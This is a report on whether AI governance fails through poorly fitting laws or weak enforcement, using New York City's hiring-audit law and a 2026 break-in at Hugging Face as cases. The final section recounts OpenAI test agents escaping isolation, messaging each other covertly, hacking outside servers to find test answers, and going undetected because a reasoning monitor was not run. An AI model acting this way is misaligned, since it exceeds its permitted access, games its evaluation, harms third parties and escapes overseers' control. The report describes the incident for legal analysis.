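# Why existing institutions fail to govern advanced AI: design mismatch or non-enforcement

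## The two explanations and who holds them

Lawyers, officials and scholars offer two competing explanations for why governments have had trouble governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first, design mismatch, is that legislators designed existing laws and agencies for other technologies, so even full enforcement would fail because the rules or the agencies' powers don't cover the relevant conduct or company, or don't apply at the right time. The second, non-enforcement, is that usable rules already exist, and officials would reduce the failure by applying them with more effort, staff or will, without new legal powers.

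What a government should do next depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is design mismatch, legislators have to write new laws and perhaps create new bodies, and extra money for existing ones would help little. Non-enforcement calls instead for budgets, staff and lawsuits, which a long campaign for a new statute may only delay.

Both explanations concern a legal system's rules, enforcers and sanctions. A rule requires or forbids something. An enforcer is anyone who may act on a breach, such as an agency, a public prosecutor or sometimes a private person with a right to sue. A sanction is the consequence imposed for a breach, such as a fine, damages, a prison term or an order to withdraw a product. Some rules apply before harm occurs. Under prior approval, for instance, a company may not sell a product until a public body has agreed, which is how the United States treats new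 medicines. Other rules apply afterwards, as when an injured customer sues the maker of a faulty ladder. These rules depend on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to its source, and they are of little use when the damage is too large for anyone to pay for.

Much of the current argument is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and about the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models increasingly work as AI agents: systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running code or using websites. An agent can therefore do damage that no person ordered. When OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, no human directed the individual steps, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

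### Design mismatch

The most familiar argument for design mismatch is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, argued in Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) that this problem forces governments to rethink how they regulate many sectors at once. Part of the lag comes from inside the agencies. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that making or revising a rule in the United States involves so many procedural steps and so much legal risk that agencies increasingly avoid it and issue informal guidance instead, which administrative lawyers call ossification.

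Speed alone does not establish a mismatch, though. A centuries-old prohibition on fraud can still cover fraud committed with new tools.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, deepened the timing argument in 1980. In the central passage, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that society can still control a technology early on, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the controls. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the early ignorance arises because a young technology keeps changing and its effects show only once firms have built it into products, spread them widely and made economic life depend on them. Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by keeping several technical options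 open and preferring technologies whose mistakes they can still correct.

In AI, the dilemma means that a rule that applies after harm may take effect only once businesses already rely on the system, while prior approval requires knowledge that regulators lack at the start. Extra inspectors would help only slightly with either problem. But a new AI statute faces the same dilemma as an old consumer law, so Collingridge is better support for the claim that control is hard than for the claim that new legislation would make it easier.

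The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distrusts the whole picture of law losing a race with technology, because nobody who uses it explains what actually goes wrong. She sorts the trouble into four kinds, which are novelty, uncertainty, poor targeting and obsolescence:

- New conduct may need a law of its own. Nobody needed rules for vehicles on fixed track until railways arrived, bringing dangers to their workers and to the communities around them.
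- An existing rule may become uncertain. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child, so a rule that gives custody to the "mother" no longer picks out one person.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers with a present impairment but probably not, on the Supreme Court's reading when she wrote, a healthy worker whose genes pointed to a future illness.
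- A rule may become obsolete. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tapes. Copying moved to the internet, and the act, still in force, brought the owners nothing for most of it.

Legal uncertainty is the weakest ground for diagnosing design mismatch, since a single court ruling can often resolve it without a new statute. Obsolescence is ambiguous because it overlaps with non-enforcement. Bennett Moses counts a law as obsolete when technology has made it prohibitively difficult to enforce, such as a ban on drugs in sport once undetectable drugs exist. Salvador's (2026) review of 62 works, *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, likewise lists reduced enforcement and compliance among the four ways in which scholars describe rules going out of date. A law that officials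 rarely apply can therefore seem to support either explanation. Telling them apart requires evidence from the particular case on whether a realistic increase in enforcement effort would revive the rule.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make a recent version of the argument, which concerns the accumulated body of law rather than any single rule. They borrow an idea from software engineering, where shortcuts taken to release a product on time make every later feature harder to build. They say regulatory debt grows when a government relies on laws meant for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology and the companies that sell it.

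Their main example is privacy. In 1973 an advisory committee at the US health department proposed a code of fair information practice: no secret databases, a right to see and correct one's own records, and no use of data beyond the purpose it was collected for. Congress wrote those principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but the act covered only federal agencies. Later laws were narrow, each addressing one sector or scandal. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for example, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. So when companies began gathering data over the internet in the 1990s, no general privacy law applied to them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, relied on its existing power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. In Ramzanali and Lenhart's view, AI developers now build on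 data, cloud and app markets that Congress never properly regulated. They accept that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary today, but think such rules would add to the debt unless Congress creates a new expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

Other writers argue that the mismatch lies in the enforcers' powers. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that the public institutes that evaluate AI models in the United States and Britain cannot set conditions on a model's release or order its recall, while the regulators that have such powers each cover only one area, such as medical devices or hiring. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly complain that outsiders who check most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Doubling an evaluation institute's staff would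 let it run more evaluations but would not give it the power to stop a release. The complaint is too broad if applied to all of government, since in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

### Non-enforcement

People who blame non-enforcement argue that the law already recognizes most of the AI harms that worry the public, such as fraud, discrimination, negligence, and trespass into other people's computers. *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* (Arnold and Musser, 2023) gives the example of hiring. Under its "four-fifths rule," the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission presumes discrimination if one protected group passes a selection process at less than 80 percent of the rate of another. The calculation is the same whether a manager or a computer program did the selecting.

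In April 2023 the heads of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officially took this position. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues declared that their existing legal authorities apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices. The Bureau had already warned lenders that it is no defence to call a technology too complex, opaque or new. The often-quoted line "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books" comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, in the FTC press release that accompanied the statement, not from the statement itself.

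The statement was a pledge, and its closing note disclaims any immediate legal effect. Four months later, Arnold and Musser observed that the FTC had published many blog posts about AI but had not yet accused any AI company of breaking the law.

Khan, now out of office, makes the argument more sharply. In a post reported in The Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products*, she said that a company that ships AI tools without adequate means to detect and stop rogue agents may be committing an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act. In an interview WBOI broadcast two weeks later, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she accused the Trump administration of "extraordinary levels of backsliding on law enforcement" against wealthy and powerful interests. Khan wants new rules for AI alongside enforcement, but objects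 when debate about them becomes a reason to delay enforcing existing law.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, expressed some support for existing law even after OpenAI's agents broke into his company. In an interview reported in the conservative outlet Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he said that many of the legal frameworks are "already here" and that the task is mainly to enforce and adapt them.

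Other writers share this premise but draw a different conclusion from it. Dickinson argues that the general law of tort, contract and crime, which courts extend case by case, was adequate for earlier technologies and is adequate for AI, and that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise holds that laws aimed at a harm adapt better than laws aimed at a technology. Bennett Moses retells an old joke from Oliver Wendell Holmes that supports their view, about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he found no law of churns.

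But Dickinson and Cato are not asking for more prosecutions. Dickinson warns of selective enforcement by officials, and Cato worries that agencies will interpret their own rules overzealously and hold back useful products. Cato also concedes that some existing regulations may fit AI badly, mostly because they restrict too much. Dickinson uses the claim that existing law covers AI to argue for legislative restraint. Khan uses it to allege neglect, so only Khan's version is a claim about non-enforcement in the strict sense.

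Hilbert's view of liability law falls between the two camps. He thinks existing doctrines suffice for most cases, and notes that at least one US court has treated an entire chatbot as a product, which opens its maker to product liability. He thinks four problems remain: dividing fault when several companies build one system, proving fault inside a model that outsiders cannot inspect, dealing with harms that surface only after release, and getting any remedy soon enough to be useful. More lawsuits under the same rules would not solve the second problem, because the claimant lacks access to the evidence. Hilbert proposes presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm and letting the company prove that it took adequate care.

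### Procedure as the missing piece

Arnold and Musser agree with the enforcement camp that many existing laws apply to AI, and with its critics that those laws will not be enough however much money agencies receive. They think the obstacles are largely procedural: who may sue, what counts as evidence, who hears the case, and who carries the burden of proof.

Their evidence is a series of historical reforms that made already recognized wrongs easier to remedy. Until the mid-19th century, the victim of a stagecoach crash could in theory sue the driver but could not testify, because the rules of evidence barred anyone with an interest in the outcome. Injured factory workers had legal claims that were too burdensome to pursue, until state governments replaced lawsuits with an administrative scheme that paid without proof of fault. In the 1970s Congress gave private citizens the right to sue polluters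 because agencies could not police widespread pollution alone, and in 1991 it gave consumers a similar right against telemarketers.

Their closest precedent for AI is the FTC's record on data security. In 2002 the agency first claimed that a company's egregious failure to secure personal information could be an "unfair or deceptive" practice, under statutory wording from 1938. It brought actions against dozens of companies over the next decade but hesitated to issue formal data security regulations. A court first explicitly held that data security fell within the agency's authority in 2015, in *FTC v. Wyndham*. The court treated the agency's earlier cases and informal statements as fair notice to companies of what the law required.

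Both camps can cite that history. An old, broadly worded statute covered a problem its drafters had never seen, and the agency was winning results with it well before the court ruled. But it took thirteen years to get a firm answer. Arnold and Musser suspect that the FTC learned from the experience and now builds up a long record of guidance before it applies an old law to a new technology. This is prudent for the agency, but it means everyone else has to wait.

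Where only a legislature can change the procedure, the failure is a design mismatch, even if the underlying prohibition fits. For example, *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that FTC Commissioner Mark Meador asked senators in April 2026 to restore the agency's power to obtain money for harmed consumers under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Hiring more lawyers would not restore that power. Some agencies and courts can write their own procedures, however, and a few federal agencies have created class actions on their own initiative. If an agency could do the same but does not, the failure is closer to non-enforcement.

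### Political choice

A third explanation is that legislators or governments knowingly chose weak rules, small budgets or inaction. This political choice can underlie either of the other explanations, since someone decides not to replace an ill-fitting law or not to fund the agency that applies a good one. Bennett Moses offers a way to distinguish political choice from an honest mismatch. Drafters are to blame for a rule that was weak from the start. If technology later upsets a rule, they may have been slow to respond, but they did not necessarily make a mistake when they wrote it.

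Simon Chesterman, writing in Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, argued that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Companies profit from releasing more powerful models. Most governments fear driving innovation abroad more than they fear regulating too little, so they settle for soft norms or wait. On this account, governments have tools but hesitate to use them.

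Officials defend such choices openly. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the country did not need more AI laws "right now" and had to remain the leader in the technology. Earlier that month, according to Townhall's *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (2026), he had said that he would not practise "regulation by prosecution" and would charge people only where they had violated a statute. Blanche would describe this as respect for the limits of criminal law, but Khan sees it as the backsliding she complains of. The FTC did confirm at the end of the month that it was investigating companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, though Khan doubts that it will do so seriously while their chief executives lunch with the president.

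One route to political choice is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Dickinson takes the mechanism from the economists George Stigler and Mancur Olson. A favourable rule brings large gains to a few firms, which will spend heavily to get it, while the costs are spread so thinly across everyone else that few people organise against it. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to help shape the rules meant to restrain them, and gives this as one reason for keeping new technology laws rare.

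Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same pressure and want a stronger public agency to withstand it. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting and let companies pay their own evaluators, though Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. They also cite a reported private call in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Such lobbying shows what companies want, but showing capture would also require evidence that officials changed course because of it.

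The privacy history central to Ramzanali and Lenhart's argument fits political choice at least as well as it fits design mismatch. Congress had the 1973 code, whose principles were general enough to become the foundation of data protection laws around the world, but applied it only to the government. Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves attribute this limit to growing enthusiasm among both parties in Washington for leaving industry unregulated.

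## What evidence would tell the two apart

Almost any failure to govern a technology fits both explanations if it is described in general enough terms. "The agency did nothing" may mean that it had no power to act, or that it had the power and didn't use it. Telling the two explanations apart requires finding where enforcement broke down and what would have fixed it.

### Five links

To control a risk, a government needs five things at once:

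1. Coverage: a rule forbids the harmful conduct, or requires the precaution that would have prevented it, and binds the company responsible.
2. Power: some enforcer can act on a breach while acting still helps.
3. Knowledge: the enforcer can find out about breaches.
4. Resources: it has the staff, money and expertise to pursue them.
5. Action: it does pursue them, and the penalty changes how companies behave.

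A failure of coverage or power is a design mismatch. If no rule forbids a factory's new chemical discharge, hiring more inspectors won't stop it. An agency has nearly the same problem if it can fine the factory a year after the fish die but can't order it to stop the discharge. A failure of action usually means non-enforcement, because the agency had the rule, power, evidence and staff it needed but didn't use them. The exception is a penalty too small to deter even when the agency imposes it, which is a design mismatch because only a change in the law can raise it.

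An agency's lack of information or resources can be evidence of either problem. The agency may lack information because no law requires companies to report incidents or open their records, in which case it needs a new rule, or it may receive reports and not read them, which is non-enforcement. A staff shortage normally counts as non-enforcement too, since hiring inspectors requires no new legal power. But some rules would work only with an inspector in every office, which no plausible budget would cover. Those rules are badly designed, even if unlimited money could in theory make them work.

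Several links can also be broken at once, so fixing only one may have no effect. Suppose the factory's discharge is legal and the agency also has no staff. Neither hiring staff nor banning the discharge would work alone. Someone who saw only the hiring fail would blame the law's design, and someone who saw only the ban fail would blame enforcement, although both problems contribute.

### Changing one thing at a time

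Two counterfactuals distinguish the explanations. If a realistic increase in the government's enforcement effort would reduce the harm under the existing rules, non-enforcement was at least part of the cause. If changing the rules would reduce the harm with the same effort, the design was at fault. Each explanation therefore predicts a different pattern of evidence, and a result that fits one column below generally counts against the other.

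| Evidence | If design mismatch is the cause | If non-enforcement is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Officials enforce the existing rule vigorously | The harm continues | The harm falls |
| Two places have similar rules but enforce them differently | The harm is similar in both | The harm is lower where enforcement is stronger |
| A new rule arrives without extra staff or money | The harm falls | Little changes |
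| The enforcer's past cases | Courts reject cases for lack of legal authority | The enforcer knew of breaches and did not act |

Governments rarely change one thing at a time. A legislature that passes a new law after a scandal tends to fund it too, so a later improvement could come from the law or the money. Comparing places is also difficult, because those that enforce more strictly differ in other ways. Counts of violations can mislead because inspectors who look harder find more. In the first years of a successful crackdown, recorded breaches may rise while harm falls.

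American discrimination law currently offers something close to a natural experiment. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits hiring practices that look neutral but screen out one group without being necessary for the job, which lawyers call disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, with Burrows as chair, had begun applying existing law to hiring technology, and that the Trump administration is now attacking the disparate-impact provisions. Fourteen state attorneys general say in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, that disparate-impact claims remain lawful and enforceable.

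Congress has not rewritten the act. If biased screening software spreads in the other 36 states but not in those fourteen, the most likely reason is the difference in effort. The comparison would be imperfect because Illinois, one of the fourteen, also has a new law on AI in employment.

### When the fine is too small

A company considering a profitable violation can compare what it stands to gain with the penalty it should expect. Call the gain G, the penalty F, and the chance of actually having to pay the penalty p. The expected penalty is p times F, so a penalty deters only if

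pF > G, which is the same as p > G/F.

Since p cannot exceed 1, a penalty smaller than the gain never deters, however good the enforcers are.

Suppose an AI developer can save $20 million by skipping a legally required safety test. If the largest possible penalty is $1 million, the developer gains at least $19 million even if the agency always catches it. If the penalty is $600 million, skipping the test loses money on average once the chance of being penalised exceeds 20/600, or about 3.3 percent.

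With the larger penalty, effort matters a great deal, because p is the chance that the agency notices the violation, times the chance that it then brings a case, times the chance that it wins. If those chances are 10, 50 and 60 percent, p is 3 percent and the developer still gains by skipping the test. If better monitoring raises the chance of noticing to 12 percent, p rises to 3.6 percent and the developer no longer gains by skipping it.

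Under the $1 million cap, the same monitoring would achieve nothing. An agency that can win only $1 million from a company worth billions may sensibly send its lawyers elsewhere, and an outsider could easily mistake the resulting lack of cases for a lack of will. A cap far below the gain from a violation is therefore a design flaw that looks like weak enforcement. This matters when judging statutes such as California's frontier AI law, which has a $1 million cap.

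The inequality assumes that a company knows p and cares only about money, but companies also fear bad publicity and court orders, and executives fear personal consequences. New York City's consumer agency made use of that last fear in January 2026 when it sued both Motoclick and its chief executive over unpaid minimum wages, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

If a violator must also give up the gain G as well as pay F, the condition becomes p(F + G) > G. With the $1 million penalty, p would have to exceed 20/21, or about 95 percent, which is conceivable but unattainable in practice. Whether an agency can recover the gain depends on its statute, so that power is also a matter of design.

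### Regulators as witnesses

What officials say about whether their agency lacks powers or effort is weak evidence, because they have incentives that have little to do with the law. An agency head who wants a larger remit gains by calling the current one inadequate. One whose agency has just failed would rather blame a lack of powers than a lack of effort. An official whose government opposes regulation has a strong incentive to call existing law sufficient, as Attorney General Blanche did in remarks Townhall reported.

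The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's record on AI shows that official statements can change greatly while the law stays the same. In April 2024 the commission joined other federal agencies in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which repeated that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems. In 2025, under a new president, the commission removed its guidance on AI in employment. The federal statutes still apply to automated hiring decisions, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out, but anyone who had relied on the commission's publications would have thought the law had changed.

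Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when an official admits that the agency could have done better with the powers it had. A request for a specific power is more credible if the agency made it before a failure became public, and more credible still if the agency tried to act without the power and lost in court.

Specific requests are also easier to check than general ones. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the AI strategy of Sam Levine, commissioner of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, stresses enforcing existing laws. But Levine also supports a bill that would let the department challenge "unconscionable" business practices directly. WilmerHale explains that the department must currently complete a lengthy rulemaking before it can bring such a case.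 Anyone can confirm that requirement in the city's code without having to trust Levine.

### Attempts to count

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez's *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, published by Brookings, describes a review of the academic literature that found 50 regulatory gaps, existing or expected, that AI causes in the United States. Gutierrez sorted them using an adapted version of Bennett Moses's four categories. Six gaps (12 percent) were novel, 10 (20 percent) involved obsolete rules, 13 (26 percent) involved rules that covered too much or too little, and 21 (42 percent) involved uncertainty about how a rule applied.

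The review dates from an earlier period of AI, and its examples mostly involve single-purpose machines. One example of an obsolete rule was California's 20 percent insurance discount for safe drivers, which serves no purpose once the car drives itself. One example of a novel gap was the difficulty of running a conventional clinical trial on x-ray software that keeps changing as it learns. Gutierrez concluded that few if any of the gaps required an overhaul of government, and that adapting existing rules would address most of them.

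The 12 percent is much too low to be the share of AI problems that need new law, though people who favour enforcement might like to read it that way. Rules that cover the wrong things also need rewriting, which brings the share that plainly requires a changed rule to at least 38 percent. Some of the obsolete rules would add to that. The 42 percent marked uncertain could go either way, depending on whether a court ruling would settle them.

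Gutierrez looked for gaps in the rules, so the review would have missed sound rules that nobody enforced, and it cannot show how common non-enforcement is. It also gives a quirk of car insurance the same weight as the lack of a settled definition for autonomous weapons, and it depends on what scholars had chosen to write about.

A more recent count, from April 2026, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of AI risk. The instruments included the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration that governments issued at a 2023 summit, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An instrument scored 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for containing some provisions against it and 3 for also including a means of enforcement. The mean of all 609 scores was 0.64. Voluntary company policies did surprisingly well. On keeping AI systems under control, Anthropic's averaged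 2.3, while the EU AI Act averaged 1.3.

The low mean is weak evidence of how well people are protected. Most instruments address only a few risks, so adding an excellent but narrow law would lower the mean. The list also omits the general law of fraud, negligence and discrimination, which the case for existing law relies on. A score of 3 means that a text provides for enforcement, whether or not officials have ever enforced it.

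*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly an AI policy text emphasises aims such as safety or competition, and explicitly makes no claim about whether the policy works. These scores can help find missing coverage, but they cannot show non-enforcement, because the evidence for that is what officials did after the text became law.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

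The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) shows how both failures can occur together. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

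The audit is simple arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

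The researchers declined to call this mass defiance of the law, though it looks like it, because they couldn't tell how many of the employers the law covered. Under the department's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview doesn't need an audit. Two employers can therefore use identical software while the law applies to only one of them, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered.

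Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for the ambiguity of a missing audit, which might mean that an employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or paid for an audit and hid the result.

A longer search did not resolve this. Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found 116 audits, including audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public register, and some employers overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

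Stronger evidence of non-enforcement came in December 2025 from the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, who reviewed the department's first two years of enforcing the law and called its system ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public help line, to complain about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

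That second review is unusually close to a controlled comparison, because the rule and the companies were the same and only the reviewers' care differed. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but the gap between 1 and 17 is too wide to blame on how the law was drafted. The department also agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, in effect conceding, against its own interest, that it could have done more with the powers it had.

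The department received very few complaints, and the reason is harder to classify. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that it never checked whether its system for receiving them worked, which is weak enforcement. But candidates can hardly complain about software nobody told them about, and an employer that skips the audit will probably skip the notice too. *Null Compliance* adds that the law gives the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative. The commissioner does have general authority to issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale. If that authority covers hiring software, the department chose to rely on complaints; if it doesn't, the gap is in the law the council wrote.

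Other findings concern what the law requires, which more enforcement would not change. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes, imposes no obligation when an audit reveals a disparity. An employer whose audit shows that its software advances half as many women as men may post the result and keep using the software. Every employer in the city could comply fully while the software discriminated exactly as before. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but somebody else would have to enforce them.

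The law also places its duties on employers, although most of them lease the software from vendors that hold the model and its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Older law may reach these vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing the vendor Workday under federal discrimination law, and in July 2024 a court let the claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated their screening to it, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. So a new rule can also fit badly. The council wrote its law specifically for AI, yet missed a company that a general statute may well cover.

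Employers also have an incentive to hide bad audits, because publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination. *Null Compliance* reports that several audit firms told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results fit that account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8, while people in the auditing business said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that mark.

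The deterrence condition helps explain why some employers don't publish. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. If an employer expects publication to cost it more than that in lawsuits, the fine won't persuade it to publish, even if it is certain to be caught. But the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If each applicant counts separately, an employer that screens 1,000 people in a day could owe $1.5 million for that day alone, and better enforcement would matter much more. A ruling on how to count violations could therefore do more to get employers to publish than hiring more enforcement staff.

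The right diagnosis for Local Law 144 therefore depends on which failure is meant. Weak enforcement and the narrow definition, which lets employers exempt themselves, each partly explain why few employers publish audits. If the failure is that hiring software discriminates, the main fault is in what the law requires, because full compliance would not require an employer to change anything. Political choice also contributed. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying shaped both the definition and the decision to leave disability and age out of the audits.

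Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of what the employer has published. This different duty would make Illinois a useful comparison with New York, but it's too early for results. Cunningham and Witt also report that Illinois has postponed its detailed rules on notifying workers.

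New York is now trying the other counterfactual, stronger enforcement with the duties in Local Law 144 unchanged. Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan, took over the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2026. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, and in September the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month, it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over the pay of more than 260,000 workers, according to WilmerHale. Separately, a court or tribunal order requires one employment agency to pay about $2.27 million in penalties, the department reports.

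The department's campaign on sick leave suggests where extra effort works best. In February 2026, the department wrote to more than 56,000 employers and announced that it would compare their payroll records with typical rates of sick leave, according to National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026). Virtually every employer in the city owes its workers this leave, so a payroll with hardly any sick days is suspicious, but an employer with no bias audit on its website may not be required to have one.

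If non-enforcement was the main problem with Local Law 144, the larger department should bring about many more published audits within a year or two, including some with bad results. If the design was the main problem, investigators will keep meeting employers who say, perhaps truthfully, that the software's score never counts for more than the interview. In October 2026 the mayor proposed a law that would let individuals and nonprofits sue over unfair and unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If it passes and covers hiring software before the answer is clear, the rules and their enforcement will both have changed, and it may be hard to tell which change made the difference.

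## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: hacking law and liability law

The laws that might apply to the break-in at Hugging Face are older and more general than New York's Local Law 144, which the city's council wrote with AI in mind. They are a federal hacking statute from 1986, the common law of negligence, and California's law on unfair business practices and public nuisances. The break-in is therefore a good test of the claim that existing law already covers what AI does.

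### The break-in

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and use security flaws in software. It left off safeguards that it applies to its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do. OpenAI meant the models to work separately and without internet access. It reported on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that agents had found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and that some had begun looking for the test's answers on other companies' computers.

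On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the public internet. By the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted more than 1,200 agents that had used the unauthorized message board and about 700 that had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents obtained some private data, but that there was no evidence they had tampered with the public models and datasets. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, and they kept going only because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring would check how they had got them.

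Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. After an internal security alert, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models on 19 and 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called the event an unprecedented cyber incident and added a week later that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at the end of the month, according to Fortune (2026).

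The weeks before the attack matter most to a court deciding who is to blame. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

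Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models on 30 July. Independent researchers linked OpenAI agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI has said it is investigating.

### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is still the main federal law against hacking. Its best-known offences apply to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a person who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

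Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI, the document would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. This is a good argument about what the law ought to cover, but it doesn't show that current law covers the case, because swapping in an employee also supplies the human intention that was missing. Ohm seems to accept this. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he also warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws.

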